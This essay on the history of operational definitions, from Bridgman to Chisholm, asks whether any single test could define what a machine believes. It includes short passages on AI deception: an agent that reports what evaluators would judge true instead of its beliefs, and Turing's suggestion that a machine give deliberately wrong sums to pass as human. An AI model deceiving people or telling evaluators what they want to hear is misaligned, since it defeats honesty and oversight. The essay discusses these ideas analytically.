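# Why no single test defines what a machine believes

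## What it takes to test a machine for a belief

Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked when it is right to say that a machine believes something, and whether one fixed procedure could decide this. People already attribute beliefs to ordinary software. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) described a customer who complains that a reservation program knows he wants a seat to Boston, and can give him one, but won't. The complaint may be a figure of speech, but it may also be the shortest accurate description of the problem.

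Whether a machine believes what it says matters once it gives advice. A program that tells a caller something false has made a mistake if it believes the statement, and has lied if it believes the opposite. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make this point about deception, which requires knowingly misleading someone. (A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it.) Honesty also depends on belief. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs. They want such systems because an advanced machine may know things its developers do not.

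People disagree about whether present machines have beliefs at all. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) sets out the objection that a language model may answer the same question differently for different users, so its output cannot be a faithful record of stable inner states. The paper also reports the view that whether machines have beliefs is largely an empirical question. If so, answering it requires testing for beliefs, and it matters what a test result establishes.

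### Belief, content and attribution

In everyday English, the words "I believe" are a poor guide to belief. They can signal a strong, faith-like conviction or that the speaker is unsure, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief*. In philosophy, a belief is roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). People can hold a belief without thinking about it at the time. A librarian believes all day that her building has a front door, though she hardly ever thinks about it.

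Beliefs also affect what people do, though seldom alone. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example, a woman walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. If she didn't want a beer, she wouldn't go, even with the same belief.

A machine's belief can be defined as a state in which the system takes something to be true, and which can guide what the system infers, says and does. This definition leaves open what the state consists of and whether the system has to be conscious. It also leaves "takes something to be true" unexplained, and the rival theories of belief are largely attempts to explain it.

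What a system believes is the content of its belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, if you believe that a is F, the content of your belief is that a is F, and your belief is true if and only if a is F. The content is distinct from its wording, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same content. A machine might represent the content that a library branch is closed on Mondays as an English sentence, a German sentence or a row of digits. Content can also occur without belief. One person may hope that the branch is closed on Mondays while another doubts it, and a program may store the sentence "the branch is closed on Mondays" in a list of proposals for next year's timetable.

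An observer who says that a system has a certain belief is attributing that belief to it (McCarthy calls this ascription). Observers sometimes get these attributions wrong.

### Evidence and definition

Suppose someone proposes a test for a machine's beliefs, such as asking it a question or searching its memory. The dispute depends entirely on what that person takes a positive result to be.

A pregnancy test supplies evidence. The line on the strip goes with a hormone and the hormone goes with pregnancy, and when the strip stays blank for a woman who turns out to be pregnant, everyone agrees that the strip was wrong. A chess rating works differently. The rating is the number that a federation's formula yields from a player's results, and behind the number there is no further fact about the rating for the formula to get wrong. (The number may misjudge the player's strength, but strength is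 something else.)

We can treat a test of belief as evidence, like a pregnancy strip, where a positive result makes the belief more likely, or as a definition, like a chess rating. Treating it as a definition means adopting a single-test criterion: a system believes p, where p is any content, if and only if one stated procedure gives a positive result for p. This applies to machines the doctrine of the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009).

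The claim that a system believes p "if and only if" it tests positive for p has two parts. Every system that tests positive believes p, and every system that believes p tests positive. A miss occurs when a system believes p but does not test positive, and a false hit occurs when a system tests positive but does not believe p.

Evidence can survive a fair number of both. What counts is how much more often the test comes out positive when the belief is present than when it is absent. By Bayes' rule,

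odds of B after a positive result = odds of B before × P(T given B) / P(T given not-B).

If a test detects nine in ten beliefs and gives a false hit in one in ten cases where there is no belief, its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A positive result then turns even odds into odds of nine to one. The test is useful even though it misses a tenth of the beliefs it looks for. A criterion has to be right in every case, so one clear miss or one clear false hit makes it false.

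Those who define belief by a single test can reply that if believing p just is getting a positive result, the test cannot miss a belief or detect one that isn't there. Anyone who reports such a failure must then be using "belief" in some other sense. The critic has to show that people had that other sense in mind when they asked about the machine, and that it is useful in ways the test result is not, such as for predicting what the machine will do next or distinguishing a lie from an error. Counterexamples alone will not persuade a defender who is willing to change the subject, but they do show what the defender gives up by changing it.

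The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls acting as though p is true pretty good evidence that someone believes p. It describes a division among philosophers over whether being disposed to act that way is "tantamount to believing" p or "merely an outward sign of belief". Even philosophers who take the first view have a broad pattern of behaviour in mind, such as assenting to p, showing surprise if p turns out false, and relying on p in one's plans. No single test covers that whole pattern, so a philosopher can define belief by behaviour and still reject every single-test criterion.

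A single test can also be very good without defining what a machine believes. Smolin and Wilder collected 500 cases in each of three fields, one of which was whether a given patient should be tested for kidney disease. They put 16 prompts about every case to each of several language models and treated every reply as a noisy measurement of a single underlying degree of belief. With the best models, a plain request for a probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other replies together. They still decline to equate the reply with the belief, and their results support this, since the same request did significantly worse with weak models. How well a reply indicates the belief depends on the system, and an experimenter can find that out only by comparing the reply with other evidence.

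### Behaviour and internal structure

McCarthy distinguishes behavioural definitions, which go by what a system does or would do, from structural ones, which go by the state it is in. Tests can be divided the same way. A behavioural test puts the system in a situation and observes what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that one can learn whether a man thinks P more likely than Q by offering him a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. A structural test examines the system's records, its code or the activity of its parts. Both kinds of test can provide evidence of a belief, and people have offered both as definitions.

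For most of history, people could judge what others believed only by their behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that language models reverse this situation, and they recommend looking inside the model. A model cannot collect its winnings from a bet and might not care about money if it could, but engineers can read every number inside it and change any of them to see what happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, although nobody knows what goes on in his head. If that is right, a structural test's failure to find anything familiar in Rudolfo would be evidence against the test.

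Friedl and colleagues use a theorem to show a separate problem with relying on behaviour. They compare an agent that reports its beliefs with one that gives whatever answer a human evaluator would judge to be true. The two agents answer differently only where the evaluator would judge wrongly. From this, the paper proves that no training strategy that gives feedback on behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is perfect. The result concerns training, but anyone who tests a finished system by its answers has the same difficulty, because a tester cannot tell two systems apart using questions that both answer the same way.

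Tests of both kinds can miss beliefs that are present and detect beliefs that are absent. McCarthy notes that he may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it, and a recently paralysed person who can no longer express beliefs through movement as usual. A behavioural test that relies on speech or action would miss the beliefs in all three cases. Such a test can also detect a belief where there is none. A recorded telephone message announcing that the library is closed on Mondays gives every Monday caller the right answer, but few people would say the tape believes it.

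Structural tests can go wrong just as easily. Searching a program's memory for the English words "closed on Mondays" misses a record in German. It also gives a false positive if the words appear in a list of proposals for next year, which the program never consults when it takes a booking. Philosophers who hold that beliefs are stored representations allow for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they count a representation of p as a belief only if the system can retrieve it for relevant inferences and for working out how to get what it wants.

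### Five programs for one library

A single example makes the proposals easier to compare. One branch of a city library rents out a meeting room and is open every day except Monday. A computer program handles the bookings. It answers "closed" when a visitor asks about Monday, and it refuses requests to book the room on a Monday. Five programmers have each written a version that does exactly this. The versions differ in their route, meaning how a system comes to hold or produce a belief or, in this case, the answer that might express one.

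The stored-record version has the sentence "The branch is closed on Mondays" in its memory. When asked about Monday, it searches its memory for a sentence about that day, finds this one and prints "closed". It runs the same search before accepting a Monday booking, finds the sentence and rejects the booking.

The inference version stores a general rule, that every northern branch is closed on Mondays, and a record that this branch is northern. It does not store the sentence that this branch is closed on Mondays. In logical notation, with N for "is northern", C for "is closed on Mondays" and b for the branch, the program holds ∀x(N(x) → C(x)) and N(b). When a question or a booking comes in, the program applies the rule to b, derives C(b), acts on it and then discards it.

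In the calculation version, the programmer typed in a table of each day's opening and closing times, with 9:00 and 17:00 for Tuesday to Sunday and 0:00 and 0:00 for Monday. The table does not contain the word "closed". The program subtracts one time from the other and prints "closed" if the difference is zero. It accepts a booking only if the requested hours fall between the two times.

The version with a built-in procedure uses a routine that lists the free hours for each day from Tuesday to Sunday. The programmer left Monday out of the routine, and the program has no table and no rule about branches. When someone requests a Monday, the routine finds no free hours and rejects the request. When someone asks about opening days, the program runs the same routine and prints "closed" if it returns no hours.

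The outside-source version stores no opening days, only the network address of a computer at the library's head office. Each time a question or a booking arrives, the program sends that computer the name of the branch and the day. When the computer replies "closed", the program passes on the answer or refuses the booking, and it keeps no copy of the reply.

McCarthy's own sketch of a reasoning program includes several of these routes. The program gets new sentences by inferring them from old ones, computing them from other data, or receiving them from outside.

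A visitor who tries only the Monday question and the Monday booking cannot tell the five programs apart, but a technician with access to the code can do so in minutes. A search for the stored sentence succeeds in only one program. The programs also need different changes if the branch starts to open on Mondays. In the stored-record version, the staff delete a sentence. In the inference version, they must add an exception for this branch, because deleting the rule would affect every northern branch. The calculation version needs two new times in its table, and a programmer must change the built-in procedure. The outside-source version needs no work at the branch, because head office updates its computer and the program gives the new answer to the next visitor. If the network fails, however, that version cannot answer questions about any day, while the other four still work.

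The idea that one procedure could decide which of these programs believes that the branch is closed came from physics in 1927, and psychologists soon adopted it. Philosophers of mind tried to define belief by behaviour, and later by the causes and effects of inner states. From the 1970s on, McCarthy and the researchers who built databases of facts applied the question of what counts as belief to machines. Since 2019, researchers have studied it in language models by asking them questions and by examining their internal activity.

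## 1927–1956: Operational definitions in physics and psychology

Percy Bridgman was a Harvard physicist who studied how materials behave under extreme pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down. He had to devise a new way of measuring pressure, and he had to do this again each time he went higher. This gave him a practical reason to ask what "pressure" means where nobody has a way to measure it.

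Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, gave Bridgman another reason. Physicists had assumed that whether two distant events happen at the same time doesn't depend on who is watching. Einstein asked how anyone would find out. Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a railway platform. An observer halfway along calls the strikes simultaneous if their light reaches her at the same moment. A passenger on a moving train, sitting halfway between the same two strikes, meets the light from ahead sooner, so by the same procedure he judges that the strike ahead came first. Bridgman thought that if physicists had asked earlier how they judged simultaneity, they would have noticed that the procedure involves an observer, and Einstein's result would not have shocked them. He wanted to prevent any more such shocks.

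In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) proposed that physicists treat each concept as "synonymous" with a set of operations instead of defining it by its supposed properties. Newton had described absolute time as flowing evenly without regard to anything external, but nothing guarantees that nature contains anything like that. Bridgman required the set of operations to be unique, because otherwise the concept would be ambiguous, and he held that a concept has no meaning if nobody can carry out its operations. Since every way of measuring time is relative to something, he concluded that "absolute time" is meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that it does not exist.

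### Measuring length

Bridgman's main example was length, which McCarthy later mentioned when writing about machines. To measure a house with a rod, you lay the rod along the wall, mark where its far end falls, move the rod up to the mark and repeat. The length is the number of times the rod fits.

A moving street car is harder. You could board it with the rod and measure it as you would a house. Einstein's procedure leaves the observers in the street, with synchronised clocks. They note where the front and back of the car are at one moment, and then measure the distance between those two points. At ordinary speeds the two procedures give the same number, but at very high speeds they don't. If L₀ is the length measured on board, v the speed of the car and c the speed of light, the observers in the street get

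L = L₀ √(1 − v²/c²).

At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a car that measures 10 metres on board measures 8 metres from the street.

Large distances need other methods. To find the distance to a tree across a river, a surveyor can measure a 100-metre line along her own bank and sight the tree from both ends. If her line of sight makes a right angle with the bank at one end and a 45-degree angle at the other, the tree is 100 metres from the end with the right angle. Her calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines that obey Euclid's geometry. To find the distance to the moon, scientists can time a light signal there and back and multiply half that time by the speed of light. The signal takes about 2.56 seconds, which gives about 384,000 kilometres. For remote stars, astronomers compare how bright a star looks with how bright they expect a star of its type to be. Bridgman wrote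 that a star's distance in light years is "conceptually an entire different kind of thing" from the distance to a goal post.

Bridgman found that the measurement of length became circular at very small scales. Physicists of the time had calculated the electron's diameter, about 10⁻¹³ centimetres, from the equations of electrodynamics. To check that those equations held at such a scale, they would have had to measure lengths there, which they could do only by using the equations.

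Under Bridgman's rule, these procedures define several concepts, and strictly each should have its own name. He let physicists keep using the word "length" because the procedures agree, within experimental error, wherever two of them can be used on the same object. He regarded this as only a practical justification, since a more accurate experiment might one day show that they disagree. If we apply the rule to the library's booking programs, asking a program about Monday and searching its memory for a sentence about Monday are tests for two different things, so neither result could count against the other.

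### Objections to equating a concept with a procedure

In 1928 the philosopher L. J. Russell reviewed Bridgman's book and reduced the rule to absurdity. Green (1992) sets out the argument in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, a history of operationism (the psychologists' usual name for the doctrine). If every difference in procedure makes a different concept, then length measured with a ruler and length measured by a surveyor are two concepts. But measuring a table with my ruler also differs from measuring it with yours. Two people using the same ruler do slightly different things, and so does one person using it on Monday and again on Tuesday. Each act of measurement therefore has its own concept, and nobody ever measures the same length twice. Agreement between two rulers then means no more than a thermometer in your mouth and a tape measure around your belly both reading 37, a comparison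 Green makes in *Operationism again*.

Bridgman's partial answer was that physicists can ignore details such as the path along which they carry the rod, because experience shows that these don't affect the result. This is good enough for a working physicist, but it assumes that procedures differing in such details measure the same thing. His rule that a concept is "synonymous" with a set of operations doesn't justify that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in his defence that he never took the unity of a concept for granted and thought experimenters had to establish it. That demand is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with the word "synonymous", because if each procedure were the whole meaning of its own word, there would be no unity to establish.

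The doctrine also makes it hard to explain why scientists correct their procedures. Schlesinger (1967), in *Operationalism*, credits Russell with observing that scientists call some operations better than others, which makes sense only if those operations are better at finding something beyond themselves. Bridgman's own instructions for using a rod include a correction for temperature. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a steel metre rule that is accurate at 20 degrees is about a quarter of a millimetre too long at 40. If length is defined as whatever the rule gives, the rule cannot be too long. An operationalist can add the correction to the procedure and define length by the corrected procedure. But physicists had a reason to choose this particular correction before it was part of any definition.

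The second is a clearer case. Until 1960 scientists officially defined it as 1/86,400 of an average solar day. By then astronomers had concluded that the Earth's rotation is slightly irregular and gradually slowing. Taken literally, the definition rules this out, since an average day contains 86,400 seconds however fast the Earth turns. Astronomers had compared the Earth with the moon, the planets and better clocks, and the laws of motion fitted the observations best if the Earth's rotation varied. So they kept the laws and changed the definition. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued more generally in a 1966 book that scientific laws sometimes show that the procedures scientists originally used to apply a term were only approximately right (summarised in Michigan Tech's lecture notes *Operationism*).

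Hempel's larger worry was that Bridgman's rule would break up the laws themselves. The time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is

P = 2π √(L/g),

where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The law holds whichever way you measure L. You can even turn it around, as Schlesinger notes, and work out a length from the timing: a pendulum that takes two seconds is about 99 centimetres long. Now suppose there are three ways of measuring length and four ways of measuring time, and each defines its own concept. The one law becomes twelve, and evidence for one of the twelve is no evidence for the others. Hempel called the resulting multiplication of concepts "theoretically endless", and he thought a scientific concept earns its place partly by the number of laws it connects.

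Bridgman would not have minded this as much as Hempel did. He thought physicists should stop demanding that all of nature fit one formula, and relativity had just shown that laws which work for street cars can fail at high speeds. But physicists discover such failures by applying a familiar law under new conditions and getting the wrong answer. If "length" meant something unrelated under those conditions, the old law would make no prediction about them, so physicists could not find that it failed.

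### Carnap's reduction sentences

Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who tied the meaning of a statement to the observations that would verify it. He had some sympathy with Bridgman's aim, but his *Testability and Meaning* (1936) showed that an operational definition fails even for a property as simple as solubility in water.

Let Q₁(x,t) mean that someone puts x into water at time t, let Q₂(x,t) mean that x dissolves at t, and let T(x) mean that x is soluble. The obvious definition is that x is soluble if and only if it dissolves whenever someone puts it into water:

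T(x) ↔ ∀t (Q₁(x,t) → Q₂(x,t)).

Carnap imagines a wooden match that he burned up yesterday and that nobody ever put into water. In standard logic, a sentence of the form "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Because the match was never in water, Q₁ is false at every time and the conditional is therefore always true. By the definition, then, the match was soluble, even though wood doesn't dissolve in water.

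Carnap's remedy was to put the test condition first:

∀x ∀t [Q₁(x,t) → (T(x) ↔ Q₂(x,t))].

Carnap called the following a bilateral reduction sentence: "If someone puts x into water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves." By this sentence, a sugar lump that dissolves in a cup of tea is soluble, and a pebble that stays intact in a pond is not. But for a match that burned without ever being put into water, the sentence is true whether or not the match was soluble, so it can't determine which. Under this sentence, "soluble" has a meaning only for things that someone has put into water.

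Scientists can reduce this gap by adding laws. Carnap suggests the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so under this law the match counts as insoluble. The solubility of a substance that nobody has put into water remains undecided until someone finds a further law that covers it.

Scientists can also add further tests. Carnap's example is the strength of an electric current, which a physicist can measure by the heat in the wire, by the movement of a magnetic needle, or by the amount of silver the current separates out of a solution. To see what a second test adds, leave out the times and take two reduction sentences for the same property T:

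Q₁(x) → (T(x) ↔ Q₂(x))
Q₃(x) → (T(x) ↔ Q₄(x)).

Suppose that x is in both test conditions. Then T(x) has the same truth value as Q₂(x), and also the same truth value as Q₄(x), so those two must match each other:

(Q₁(x) ∧ Q₃(x)) → (Q₂(x) ↔ Q₄(x)).

Each reduction sentence ties the term T to one test. On its own, it is only a convention about how to use T, so no experiment could refute it. Together, the two sentences imply that the tests will agree whenever someone runs both. This claim doesn't mention T, and one experiment could show it to be false. For electric current, the claim is that a given movement of the needle always goes with a given amount of silver deposited per minute.

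If a needle's deflection and the amount of silver deposited indicated different currents, physicists would have to give up one of the two sentences linking these tests to current. They would use what else they knew about currents to choose which one. Under Bridgman's strict rule, the two tests would measure different things, so physicists would never face this choice. They would also have no reason to expect the tests to agree.

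### Intelligence, hunger and a rat's expectations

Psychologists adopted operational definitions more enthusiastically than physicists did. The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring had anticipated Bridgman in a 1923 magazine article, where he wrote that intelligence "is what the tests test". According to Green, the philosopher Herbert Feigl drew the attention of Boring and his colleagues to Bridgman's work after 1930. Behaviourists, who wanted psychology to rely on publicly observable behaviour instead of reports of inner experience, saw it as a way to make their subject rigorous.

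Boring's student S. S. Stevens became the most active promoter of operational definitions in psychology. He held that, for scientific purposes, to have an experience is to react differently to different things. An experimenter cannot observe how loud a tone seems to a listener, but she can record which tones the listener tells apart. Stevens also had a procedure for settling disputes. If two observers disagree about whether a man is angry, they can ask whether he is behaving violently, and if they still disagree, whether his movements are swift and sudden.

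The psychologist Edward Tolman wanted operational definitions for states such as hunger and purpose. He measured a rat's demand for food by counting how often it would cross an electrified grid to get some. The number of crossings rose during the first 48 hours without food, stayed about the same until 96 hours, and then fell. If the crossings define hunger, a starving rat becomes less hungry after four days. Green finds this absurd and offers the obvious explanation that the rat is too weak to run. A psychologist who equates hunger with grid crossings cannot give that explanation. Green argues that Tolman reversed Bridgman's idea, because Bridgman wanted operations to replace unobservable things, while Tolman used them as symptoms of mental states he still believed in.

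In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues defined a state very close to belief, a rat's expecting food at a certain place. The experimenter keeps a rat short of food, trains it on one path, then puts it back on that path and blocks the way. Other paths lead off, and one points straight at location L. By the definition, the rat expects food at L if and only if, under these conditions, it runs down the path that points at L. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel used this definition to illustrate Carnap's warning that anything never tested satisfies an "if-then" definition of this kind. If "soluble" means "if put in water, it dissolves", a match that burnt without ever being put in water counts as soluble. Likewise, every rat outside the experiment expects food at L, whatever it does. A definition of machine belief can fail in the same way. If a program believes that the branch is closed on Mondays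 just in case "if someone asks, it answers 'closed'", then any program that nobody asks, such as a pocket calculator's, believes it.

Hempel considered a stricter reading of "if", on which the test conditions must bring about the response by causal necessity, but he thought causal necessity was too unclear to rely on. Carnap's repair avoids the absurd result, but it attributes an expectation only to rats that are in the maze with the path blocked. A psychologist who thinks that a rat still expects food at L while it sleeps in its cage needs another principle, such as a law about how long expectations last.

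By 1945 the psychologists who called themselves operationists could not agree on what operationism committed them to. The journal *Psychological Review* sent six contributors a list of questions, including how anybody could improve a test if there were no criteria outside it. Boring answered that one could improve a test by showing that it is equivalent to something else. Bridgman answered that the original test was only the beginning of a process of gradual approximation. Both answers assume that there is more to a concept than the test that defines it.

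Another contributor was B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the period. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, he complained that nobody could take Bridgman's word "synonymous" literally and that nobody had found an equally explicit replacement that worked. Instead, psychologists wrote about defining a concept "in terms of" operations, or basing statements on them. In another excerpt from the Foundation, Skinner accepted such phrases as the outline of a programme but denied that they explained how a concept is related to an operation. He described operationism as the practice of talking about one's observations, the procedures used to make them, the logical steps between statements, and nothing else. He thought its main contribution so far had come from the words "nothing else".

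### Repairs in psychology

Psychologists still needed ways to test for things they couldn't observe. Between 1948 and 1956 they worked out how to do this without defining those things by any single test.

Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl (1948) distinguished two uses of terms such as "hunger". The word can name an intervening variable, which is shorthand for a relation between observations, such as the relation between the hours since a rat's last meal and the number of times it crosses the grid. It can also name a hypothetical construct, in this case a state inside the rat that makes it run and may have other effects nobody has yet looked for. A psychologist who uses the word in this second way risks referring to a state that doesn't exist, but she can also explain why a starving rat stops running.

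Cronbach and Meehl (1955) then asked how to judge a test of a construct such as anxiety when there is no agreed standard to compare it with. They proposed assessing the test's construct validity by checking its results against a network of laws. For example, if an anxiety questionnaire works and the psychologist's theory of anxiety is right, scores should rise before an operation, fall after a sedative and correlate with other signs of anxiety. Each successful prediction supports both the questionnaire and the theory. When a prediction fails, the questionnaire, the theory or the way the experiment was run may be at fault, and only further evidence can show which. Smolin and Wilder work in this tradition when they treat a language model's replies as noisy measurements of one underlying belief.

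Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen (1956) added that the tests should be chosen so that together they rule out rival explanations of a result. They called such tests converging operations. Psychologists had found, for instance, that people needed to see an obscene word flashed on a screen for longer than an ordinary one before they reported it. People might be slower to see obscene words, or they might see them just as fast but be embarrassed to say them. Repeating the experiment would not separate these explanations, but an experimenter can do so by asking people to swap the responses, saying the ordinary word when they see the obscene one and vice versa. If people are still slow when the obscene word is on the screen, the difficulty is in seeing it, and if they are now slow when they have to say it, the difficulty is in saying it.

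Green doubts that any of this rescues operationism. He argues that operations can converge only if there is something for them to converge on, which a strict operationist denies. He is right about strict operationism, though he also agrees that experimenters should measure whatever they study in several ways. With these repairs, psychologists kept their tests but gave up the claim that any of them was a definition.

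### What Bridgman meant, and what remains useful

Bridgman did not hold to the strict doctrine. In 1938 he conceded that "synonymous" went too far when taken out of context, and at a meeting in 1953 he said that he had "created a Frankenstein" and that he abhorred the word "operationalism". Hasok Chang, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, thinks it highly doubtful that Bridgman, a physicist reflecting on his own practice, ever meant to offer a general theory of meaning. Green replies that Bridgman's intentions matter less than what his goal required, because he could rule out any future upheaval like Einstein's only if concepts consisted of operations and nothing else. A single-test criterion for machine belief depends on the same strict doctrine.

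Chang thinks Bridgman's caution about extending a concept to new conditions is still valuable. His example is the eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood, whose kilns were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass thermometers. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and he built a temperature scale by assuming that the shrinkage is proportional to the temperature. Since his scale began above the highest temperature a mercury thermometer could show, a strict operationist would have told him that he had invented a new concept and should be content with that. Wedgwood and his customers were not satisfied with a separate scale, so he linked it to Fahrenheit's by measuring how silver expands, and arrived at 21,877 degrees Fahrenheit for his air furnace.

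The chemist John Frederic Daniell later argued that such figures could not be right. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it turns bright red, but Wedgwood's scale put its melting point four and a half times higher than red heat. Melting the silver took far too little extra fuel and air to account for such a difference. Daniell was relying on what people knew from heating and melting things. Chang counts these activities as operations too, although they measure nothing. They gave "temperature" enough meaning inside a kiln for Daniell to see that Wedgwood's thermometer was wrong.

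## 1949–1981: From behavioural tests of mind to functional roles

While psychologists were giving up single-test definitions, some philosophers tried to explain everyday words such as "believe" and "want" by what people do. The most influential was Gilbert Ryle of Oxford. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the idea that the mind is a private inner stage, which he mocked as the "Ghost in the Machine". He held that to say what someone believes is to say what that person is disposed to do. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is brittle, for example, because it would break if something hard struck it, and on Ryle's view, calling it brittle does not report anything going on inside it.

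A belief, unlike brittleness, shows itself in many ways. Ryle described a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater says so without hesitation, agrees when others say it, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters. None of these is essential, so a skater who has lost his voice can still have the belief. Some, such as imagining disasters, are not outward behaviour, and Owens (2014) argues that Ryle was not a behaviourist. Owens defends a later version of Ryle's view, in which having a belief means being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways.

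### Turing's imitation game

A year after Ryle's book, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machines, which he called the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions.

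Turing may have meant his test as a definition of thinking, or only as a way of getting good evidence of it. Mays (1952), in *Can Machines Think?*, took it as an operational definition and objected that "thinking" in this sense has little in common with what people normally mean by the word. A man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin in the racing page gets the same result as someone who has studied the horses, but he has used no judgement. Mays also imagined a machine that solves intelligence tests much faster than children do, and thought that nobody would seriously call it intelligent. "What is important is not what it does, but how it does it," he wrote. Separately, he objected that machines have no private experience.

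Turing proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he found too meaningless to discuss. A replacement need not mean the same as the original, so his proposal does not establish the philosopher Ned Block's claim, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), that Turing wanted to define intelligence for people and machines alike. Turing also granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and do badly at the game as a result. He called this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. On this reading, any machine that passes the test thinks, but one that fails might think too. In 1976 the philosopher James Moor proposed a still weaker reading, on which passing is good inductive evidence of thinking that later evidence could overturn.

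Block (1981) notes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that if passing the Turing test defines intelligence, the result can never be wrong. Yet judges can make mistakes. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block thinks it is silly to let the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are.

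The imitation game is a poor guide to what a machine believes, whatever it shows about thinking. To pass for a person, a machine has to describe a childhood it never had. Turing suggested that it should also make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. In his sample conversation, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that gave this answer to seem human would be stating something it did not believe.

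### No behaviour belongs to one belief alone

In 1957 Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm each published an argument against defining beliefs by behaviour. Geach took up another of Ryle's examples, a gardener who expects rain and so leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Geach replied, in a passage that *Ryle's Behaviorism* (Place 1999) quotes, that a gardener behaves this way if he wants the garden to do well. A corrupt servant who wanted to ruin it might expect rain just as firmly and do none of these things. Geach also mentioned Samuel Johnson's penance in Uttoxeter market-place, which Johnson may have begun by standing bareheaded until the shower came. Nobody unaware of his wish to do penance would have recognised this as expecting rain.

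The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument with an umbrella. A natural first attempt at a behavioural definition is

x believes that it is raining ↔ x would take an umbrella on going out.

The table shows what four people do when they go out.

| Believes it is raining | Other relevant belief | Wants | Takes the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The umbrella keeps off rain | To stay dry | Yes |
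| Yes | The umbrella keeps off rain | To get wet, after a week of heat | No |
| Yes | The umbrella is full of holes | To stay dry | No |
| No | The umbrella gives shade | To keep out of the sun | Yes |

The definition wrongly excludes the second and third people and wrongly includes the fourth. The obvious repair is to say that x would take an umbrella if x wanted to stay dry and believed that the umbrella would keep off rain. This handles all four people, but the definition now contains the words "wanted" and "believed". We could try to remove "wanted" by defining it through behaviour too, saying that a person wants to stay dry if he would take an umbrella on believing that it was raining. But then the definitions of the belief and the desire depend on each other.

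Chisholm worked through the same difficulty for expecting, which he thought the simplest case. In *Perceiving* (1957), he imagines that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes. A behaviourist might say that Jones is in a bodily state that meeting her there would satisfy, or that failing to meet her would disrupt. But if Jones meets his aunt and takes her for someone else, the meeting does not satisfy him, so the behaviourist has to add that he recognises her. If Jones thinks the railway station is the bus terminal, her appearance surprises him, so the definition also needs a clause about where he believes he is. If he never looks for her, or something he wants more distracts him, it needs further clauses about what he is looking for and what else he wants.

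We can define a person's beliefs by what he says only if we know what his words mean. Carnap had proposed that a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition a thing must meet before the speaker is willing to apply the word to it, and he applied this method to a robot in the same article. Chisholm's counterexample is a German speaker, Karl, who sees a fox, takes it for a dog and says yes to the question "Hund?" The fox has met the condition, so by Carnap's definition the word "Hund" applies to it. To exclude the fox, we have to say that Karl applies the word to whatever he *believes* is a dog. Using the meanings of his words to define his beliefs would then be circular.

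Chisholm allowed that a single test is sometimes enough. If someone says that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12, we can say instead, without losing any meaning, that pressing the keys marked 7 and 5 will make the register produce a slip marked 12. This works because the register does nothing else with the sum and has no beliefs or desires that could lead it to print something different.

Place does not think that the argument refutes Ryle. By Ohm's law, the current through a wire is

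I = V/R,

where V is the voltage across the wire and R its resistance. Twelve volts across 6 ohms gives 2 amperes, and so does 24 volts across 12 ohms. Nobody can predict the current from the voltage alone, yet Place counts voltage and resistance as perfectly respectable dispositional properties. Beliefs and desires could likewise be dispositions that produce behaviour only in combination.

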